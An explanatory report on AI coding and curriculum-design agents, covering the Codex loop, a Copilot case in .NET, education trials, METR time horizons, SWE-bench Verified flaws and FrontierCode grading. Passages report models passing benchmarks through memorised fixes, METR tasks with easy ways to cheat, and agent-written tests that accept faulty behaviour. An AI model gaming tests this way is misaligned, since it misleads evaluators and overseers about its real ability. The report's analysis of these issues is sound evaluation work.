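# What AI agents can and cannot yet do in software engineering and curriculum design

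## What a software or course-design agent does, and how its work is checked

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing and replies to text with text. Programmers first used such models to suggest a few lines of code at a time. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and GitHub released products that take on a whole programming job. They find the relevant files, change them, run the program and submit the result. Related systems help with curriculum design by drafting lesson plans, slides and quizzes. Curriculum design means deciding what students should learn and in what order, and preparing the lessons, materials and assessments.

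Software engineering and curriculum design both produce something other people have to use, a program or a course. They differ in how soon anyone can tell whether it works, and that difference shapes most of the evidence about them.

### The agent loop

An assistant answers one request at a time while a person does the rest of the work. For example, a teacher asks for ten quiz questions, reads them, fixes two and pastes them all into a worksheet. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan, act, see the result and continue without a person directing each step. A workflow falls between the two. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines it as a program that calls a model several times along a path a programmer fixed in advance, for instance to write an outline, check it and then write the document. In an agent, the model picks the next step, which suits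 jobs where nobody can predict how many steps there will be.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a description of each tool, the folder in which the agent is working, and rules about which files it may change and when it has to ask permission. The model then returns either a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder, or a message to the user. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and the harness then hands control back to the user. One of Codex's tools only updates a task plan, so the model can revise the plan as results come in.

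A single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the job grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, even if the job isn't done. Builders often add an outer limit, such as a maximum number of rounds, but this only catches an agent that fails to stop. An agent that stops early with a wrong answer looks the same as one that has finished the job. Anthropic warns that errors can also compound, because later steps build on an early misreading. It recommends getting facts from outside the model at every step, by running the code and checking what happens. An agent can therefore correct itself only as well as the feedback from its environment allows, and programming provides unusually good feedback.

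### One bug, from report to merge

A software project keeps its code and the code's history in a repository. To change the code, someone edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for the project to review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the next steps on GitHub, which hosts many projects' repositories. Automated checks build the program and run the test suite, which is code that checks whether the program behaves as expected. Other people comment on particular lines, and the author updates the proposal. If all goes well, someone merges it, making the changes part of the project. The project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. A project can require an approving review before any merge, according to GitHub's *Reviewing changes in pull requests*.

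Stephen Toub of Microsoft follows one small job through these stages in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026). The repository holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent can open a pull request there only when a maintainer asks for one. A developer on the team had found a bug in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. When the text contained spaces and the program had set aside little memory for the output, the decoder could wrongly report that the memory was too small. The developer filed a report with an example that reproduced the error and a brief note on the likely cause.

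A few minutes later Toub assigned the report to the agent. It found where the code lacked a condition, added it and wrote a few tests. Reviewers asked for more tests, the agent supplied them, and the team merged the change.

The same developer then noticed that the fault had other variations, so he reopened the report and submitted a second pull request. The agent's fix was correct, and the second pull request left it unchanged, but the fix covered only the case in the report. Nothing in the process had prompted the agent to look for other cases. Its tests covered the case it had fixed, so they were unlikely to reveal the ones it had missed.

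This job went smoothly partly because the team had spent months preparing the agent's setup. When Microsoft first switched the agent on in May 2025, a firewall stopped it from downloading what it needed to build .NET, so it proposed code it could neither compile nor test. Of the pull requests that maintainers decided on, they merged 38.1% of those opened before the first repairs to this setup and 69% of those opened after. The earlier figure is based on very few cases, since the agent opened only 24 pull requests that May, but the improvement is unsurprising because an agent that can't run its code can't use the results to correct its mistakes.

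### One teaching unit, from analysis to evaluation

Course designers often organize their work into the five stages of the ADDIE model: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. For example, a designer might use these stages to create a two-week unit on adding fractions for a class of eleven-year-olds.

In the analysis stage, the designer finds out who the students are, what they already know and what the school can provide. Here the objective is that students can add two fractions with different denominators and explain why the denominators have to match. The designer also learns that a third of the class can't yet recognize that 2/4 equals 1/2. In the design stage, the designer puts the lessons in order, with equivalent fractions before addition, and decides how to assess the objective. A quiz of ten sums wouldn't test the explanation, so the designer adds a written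 question. In development, the designer turns the plan into lesson notes, worksheets, slides, the quiz and a marking guide. Implementation is the teaching itself. In evaluation, the teacher compares the results with the objective and revises the unit. If most students get the sums right but can't explain them, the teacher might add a lesson the next year with paper strips cut into halves, thirds and sixths.

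A language model can draft everything in the first three stages, but the last two need a classroom. *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a team of agents writes university course materials. The system stops after development, partly because a person ought to check such materials before real students see them. For a trial run, the researchers used simulated students, language models playing the part of learners, to flag confusing phrasing or missing background. Simulated students can catch such problems, but they can't establish that anyone would learn from the materials. According to *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a paper on an AI tutoring system, earlier work had identified the gap between simulated and real learners as a fundamental problem. Yao and colleagues say they measured how much revision the materials needed from teaching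 staff, rather than how much students learned.

### Why the feedback differs

A programmer can run the new Base64 tests on the old code and see them fail, then run them on the new code and see them pass. Only the code has changed between the two runs, so it almost certainly explains the different results. A small test takes seconds, and anyone can repeat it. Bigger checks are slower (a full build of the .NET repository can take more than 20 minutes even on a fast machine), but an agent can still revise and recheck its code many times a day.

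No one can do this with a class, because students who have learned to add fractions can't unlearn it and take the unit again with a different worksheet. Next year's class has different students and perhaps another teacher. The nearest substitute is a randomized trial, which assigns people, classes or schools by chance to use a tool or not. The two groups then differ only in the tool and by chance, and with enough people in each group the chance differences mostly cancel out.

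Trials of this kind take weeks or months. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarize several in a November 2026 review for Stanford University's SCALE initiative. In one from Sierra Leone, teachers included a Google chat tutor (an assistant, not an agent) in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores among the 1,423 students in the trial rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to ordinary lessons. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers use it to put results from different exams on one scale. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.258 SD would move a student from the middle to a point above roughly 60% of the comparison group. That is a sizable effect for eight weeks, but the trial took eight weeks of many people's time to produce one number,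 while a software test suite returns hundreds of results in minutes.

The measured result of a lesson plan also depends partly on the classroom, unlike the test result for a Base64 decoder. The same plan can do well with one teacher and badly with another. In another trial from the review, 6,997 American middle-school students practiced mathematics on a computer, some with hints from an AI tutor. The hints raised performance on a practiced item only where the software also required three correct answers in a row before students moved on, and even then the broader measure of learning did not improve. In a third trial, human tutors received live suggestions from an AI assistant, and the students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most.

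### Five yardsticks

Researchers and companies judge this work in at least five ways, and success by one of them is weak evidence of success by another.

| Yardstick | For a program | For a course |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Does it do what the test suite checks? | Do automatic checks find the materials complete and in working order? |
| Expert acceptance | Does a maintainer merge it? | Does an experienced teacher approve it? |
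| Survival in use | Is the code still in place months later? | Does the teacher use the unit again? |
| Time saved | Did people spend fewer hours, counting review? | Did people spend fewer hours, counting revision? |
| Effect on the people served | Are the users better off? | Did the students learn more? |

The quality of a test depends on who wrote it, and increasingly the agent writes the tests. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines that the agent added to .NET in merged pull requests. In its account, Microsoft warns that such tests sometimes treat faulty behavior as correct, so a later fix fails the test.

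A maintainer's decision also depends on more than whether the code works. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71% of them, and the researchers read a sample of 600 that were not merged. Failed builds or tests accounted for 99 of the 600, while 142 duplicated work in another pull request and 228 closed without meaningful engagement from any person. A rejection may therefore reflect how much attention a project gave the pull request more than the quality of the code.

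Whether merged code stays in place takes longer to measure, and the results are easy to overinterpret. The .NET team later reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of everyone else's, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The Base64 fix counts as a success by this measure even though it left half the problem unsolved.

How much time an agent saves depends on whose time is counted. On a flight in January 2026, Toub started nine pull requests from a phone, and later estimated that they had created five to nine hours of review work, much of it for colleagues.

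Intermediate measures can all improve without a corresponding improvement in the final outcome for the people being served. In a university trial from the Walker and colleagues review, eleven teaching assistants graded economics essays with or without comments suggested by an AI assistant. Those with suggestions gave more and better feedback in the same time, and their students handed in stronger revisions, but the students did not score significantly higher on a later test.

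An invented case shows how much the two ends of the table can differ. A school asks an agent to write a practice program for the fractions unit. The tests check that the program marks answers correctly, that the hint button works and that scores are saved. Every test passes. The school's programmer approves the code, the program runs all year without a fault, and teachers no longer mark worksheets in the evening. But the third hint shows the full answer, as the school requested. Within a day, students are pressing the button three times to get it, and they do worse on the written quiz than classes randomly assigned to keep using paper worksheets. More tests of the same kind would not detect the lower quiz scores, because they check only whether the program works as specified.

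### What the education studies tested, and when

Most education studies test assistants, even when their titles suggest otherwise. Li and Zheng (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents*, reviewed 52 studies in a field where "agent" traditionally means a virtual character that talks with students. One of their examples, the Python Pedagogical Agent, runs entirely in a ChatGPT window, where students ask questions, submit code and read the replies. *Teaching with AI* (2025) covers 58 studies of "AI agents" in programming education, and 40 of them involved chatbots. Researchers study tools for teachers much less than tools for students. In the review by Walker and colleagues, only 12 of the 52 papers that met its standard for causal evidence dealt with tools for teachers.

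*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* cites a pooled analysis of 35 experiments, with 4,193 participants, in which ChatGPT raised learning outcomes by 0.67 standard deviations. Nearly all of those experiments supplemented ordinary teaching with ChatGPT, so the figure can't be used to predict how much students would learn from a course designed by an agent.

Every result also reflects the models available at the time. Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on three OpenAI models from 2024. Many of the trials in the Stanford review used GPT-4o or older models, while the reviewers used Claude Opus 5.5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to help edit their text. Software results also become outdated, though they are published sooner. In the .NET repository, the agent's merge rate among decided pull requests rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in early 2026. Over those months the models improved, the team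 wrote better instructions, and people learned which tasks to give the agent. The monthly figures don't show how much each change contributed.

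## How long a software task an agent can finish

Researchers can measure how much the models themselves have improved, apart from their instructions and the people using them, by giving each new model the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, does this with software tasks. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs.

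The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. An agent with a five-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, whether it works for twenty minutes or all night. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives debugging one failing test as a typical one-hour task and writing a simple browser game as a task of about eight hours.

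### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times people with the right expertise as they attempt each task, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. If nobody finished a task, or nobody tried it, METR estimates its length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt.

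Human time turned out to predict the agents' success well. Models almost always managed the tasks that people finished quickly, and did worse as the tasks grew longer. METR's explanation was that agents have more trouble stringing together a long sequence of actions than they have with the single steps. So for each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

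P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is one half. The probability rises toward 1 for shorter tasks and falls toward 0 for longer ones, and b sets how quickly it changes. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from 10 to 20 hours.

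Two points are enough to recover the whole curve. Take, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that newer ones have long since overtaken. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(137/25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That is b × 2.45 = 1.386, so b is about 0.565. For a one-hour task, log₂(137/60) is 1.19, and the formula gives a success rate of about 66%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57.

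The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful to someone who plans to check everything it produces, provided checking takes little effort, but anyone who would rather not check has to keep to much shorter tasks.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account in 2025. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task, counted in human minutes, however far into the task it has got. Its success rate then decays the way a radioactive element does, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

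P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. The half-life, h, is the curve's only parameter, so once METR has measured it, the success rate at every other task length follows. The idea can therefore be tested against a published 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which should be 0.32h for every agent.

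Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, tdo lists horizons of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, where Ord's model predicts 30 minutes at 80%. In both cases, reliability drops sooner than Ord's model predicts. On the longest tasks, reliability is higher than it predicts, as the two curves for GPT-5 show.

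| Task length for a human | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

This test is weaker than it looks, because METR reads the 80% figure off its own fitted curve. The test therefore compares one curve with another, and only the success rates on individual tasks could show which fits better. One natural explanation for the mismatch is that tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for an agent. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, its suite contained 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the model solved four of these reliably, ten more at least some of the time, and five never. Averaging over tasks of such varied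 difficulty flattens the curve, because the agent fails some short tasks, which lowers the left end, and solves some long ones, which raises the right. A constant failure rate could therefore hold within each task and still not describe the average.

Ord's model is probably best used as a rough rule. It explains why an agent that looks impressive at a 50% success rate can be unusable when 99% is required, but anyone who used it to decide what to give an agent would choose tasks that are too long.

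### From seven months to under four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised the measurement in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or dropped tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of those, along with figures for Opus 4.6 from Cotra and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data.

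| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
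| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. The doubling time since 2019, calculated using older estimates for models before 2023, remained 196 days. It was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17, so forecasts based on the same chart can differ widely.

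In the latest update, dated November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that bear on speeding up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

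Those two figures are consistent with each other. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 gives 40 hours by early October 2026. They are weaker evidence that progress has sped up since January, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days that METR had already found using different starting dates.

In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, a full work week. By March, after Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

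### How firm the numbers are

Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Those tasks largely determine the scores of the strongest models, so the newest models' time horizons depend heavily on these estimates.

METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting only people's successful attempts also biases the horizons downward, and accounting for the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

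The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. This makes sense because if METR's human times were all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too short by that factor, and the ratio between an old model and a new one would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more worrying. For example, METR may have put stronger engineers on the harder tasks. Their faster times would make those tasks look too short and the measured trend too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

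METR also has too few tasks that the best models fail. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks on both sides of that length. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its own tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. When only a handful of tasks are beyond the model's reach, a sample that leaves out two or three of them produces a much higher horizon. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is more than five times the central estimate. Cotra rightly does not take the 12 hours literally, but the model solved 14 of 19 very long tasks at least some of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon much below the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer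 ones.

The measured horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one, a rise of 55% with no change to the model. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, as one would expect when a suite grows without a strict rule for what to include. The software that runs the tests had a smaller but not negligible effect. On the same old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with METR's original testing software and 164 with its replacement, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Those differences are well within the confidence intervals, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did do better under the original software.

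A more technical objection is that the formula assumes every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere the assumption is close to right. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. This may have made progress in those two years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since.

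Measuring a task by how long it would take one person becomes questionable once the task takes a work week or more. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is much easier to divide, and Cotra suspects that many of the largest software projects are collections of jobs that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing and others writing code. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack the wider picture might take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead.

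### What METR found when it tested the Mythos models

METR also examines some models before their release, and it quickly ran out of hard tasks for Anthropic's Mythos models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but did not get one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved.

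METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Neither weakness is a failure of programming skill. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information to be confident in that conclusion.

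In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. These included a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a task called Sunlight, in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Anthropic later cited METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the model's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research was in line with current trends. The findings would support that view more strongly if METR had worked from separate evidence.

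In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based these judgments mainly on the training contest and, again, on information from Anthropic. METR does this work without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

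### Tasks that need judgment

Nearly all the horizons above come from tasks that a program can score, and models have had a particular advantage on those tasks. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can recognize success immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

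In one exercise in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, meaning tests of what other AI systems can do, and METR researchers scored the designs. The task is a good choice because no program can do the scoring, and METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they can tell a useful one from one that is merely plausible. It is also closer to curriculum design than anything else in METR's work, since the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it.

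The published accounts of the outcome don't quite agree. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The first two statements can both be true if the bar marks a competent attempt and not something METR would use, but neither account defines it. The safest reading is that the designs improved a good deal in a year but did not yet save METR's researchers from designing their own.

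In another exercise, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar test in September, when one of the five tasks in its examination of Opus 5.5 was a set of conceptual arguments that came with ratings (METR 2026). No test suite can check an argument, so the closest thing to a right answer is the judgment of careful readers, who may disagree. There is so far no doubling time for tasks that depend on judgment, and according to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

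Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in messy real work, because they select for well-defined tasks that a machine can mark. He calculates that at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the METR horizons for these models from scores on a general index of AI capability instead of using METR's own measurements, and any error in that conversion affects the ratios. His claim that benchmarks exaggerate is easier to defend, because OpenAI reports that its models do less well on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

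For programming itself, METR has separately compared automatic scores with human judgment, by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed their tests.

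## When code that passes its tests is good enough to merge

Those patches, or sets of code changes, came from SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard benchmark for coding agents for about eighteen months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Many of the claims people made about agents in those years rest on its scores.

### How SWE-bench Verified worked

Each problem begins with a real report of a bug or missing feature that a project has since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent gets the text of the report and a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and has to produce a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. The tests in one group fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The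 rest pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes.

The hidden tests come from the pull request that originally solved the problem. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark's creators automatically collected merged pull requests and kept those that had also changed the project's tests. The first version, from 2023, drew on 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its descriptions were too vague, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers looking at each, and kept 500, which are called "Verified" because of this check.

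### Why OpenAI dropped it

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require details that the description leaves out. For example, the tests for a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the description, so the tests crash on a correct patch that uses any other name. In another 26, the tests check for functionality that isn't in the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests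 cover all three. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces faults like these to the tests' origin in pull requests. A developer writes those tests to confirm one particular change and has no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. It had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Given only the identification number of a problem from Django, a framework for building websites, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed lines.

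Contamination does the most damage when tests are unfair, because an agent that remembers the original fix can pass a test that it would fail if it worked only from the description. The tests for another Django problem require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and the approximate Django release that introduced it.

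Later scores make this hard to dismiss. If 82 of the 500 problems are close to impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it should score no more than about 84%. Digital Applied (2026) reports 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That leaves 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have guessed its way through some of them, since a strong programmer can often predict what a project would call a function. But nobody can tell from the score how much is skill and how much is memory. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

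### What maintainers made of the patches that passed

A project might not want a patch that passes its tests, even if the tests are fair and there is no contamination. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often that happens ("main" is the official version of a project's code). Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches. The projects were scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, which runs tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The problems they addressed were mostly small, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

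The maintainers worked in GitHub, much as they normally would. METR told them that the patches had passed automatic tests, but not which ones came from AI. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

To measure how much maintainers' decisions vary, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Patches as good as merged human work should therefore be accepted about 68% of the time, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%.

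After this correction, acceptance still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 80 pass the tests, for a benchmark score of 80%. Maintainers accept 27. Dividing 27 by 0.68 to adjust to the standard of ordinary human work gives 40 mergeable patches, so the score overstates the usable work by a factor of two. Someone also has to read all 80 to find the good ones, because the tests can't separate them. In METR's own data, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and the mergeable share was 24 points lower, at 32%, which gives a slightly smaller factor of about 1.8.

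For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code, or was just poorly written, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A patch can pass every test and still not fix the problem, because the tests cover only some cases. The mix of reasons changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

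METR also converted the results into time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. The horizon shrinks by much more than a factor of two because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a lower rate at every length makes the 50% point fall at a much shorter task. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

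### First drafts and finished work

The main objection to the study, which METR raises itself, is that the agents had only one attempt. In a real project, a reviewer asks for changes and the contributor makes them, as happened with the Base64 fix in .NET. The human patches in the comparison were the final merged versions, most of which had gone through this kind of exchange, so METR was comparing first drafts with finished work. Complaints about style are also among the easiest to act on. If one round of comments made half of the 40 rejected patches in the example above acceptable, 60 would be usable, and the benchmark score would be a third too high instead of twice what it should be.

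This reply is convincing about what the models are capable of. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit, and expects that better instructions could remove many of the remaining faults. The reply is a weaker defense of the benchmark score, because every round of comments takes a maintainer's time, and maintainers can't tell from a score of 80% how many rounds the patches will need.

The study's models are also old, and its data don't show whether the gap has since narrowed. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance did, but the result depends on which models are included. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4 points a year with a standard error of 12, so the gap could have been growing, shrinking or staying the same.

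### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. The agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a new contributor would.

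For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks as blockers the ones a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. Cognition runs each model five times on each task and averages the scores.

The list draws on several kinds of check. Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and whether it breaks anything. The grading program also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. To avoid the trouble with `get_annotation`, a language model adapts the maintainer's tests to the names the agent chose. Another language model checks whether the patch meets the maintainer's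 written standards for style and design.

In one task, the agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a C++ program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. This doesn't change the output, so no test of the output could catch it. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer had listed this as a problem that blocks merging, so the patch scored zero.

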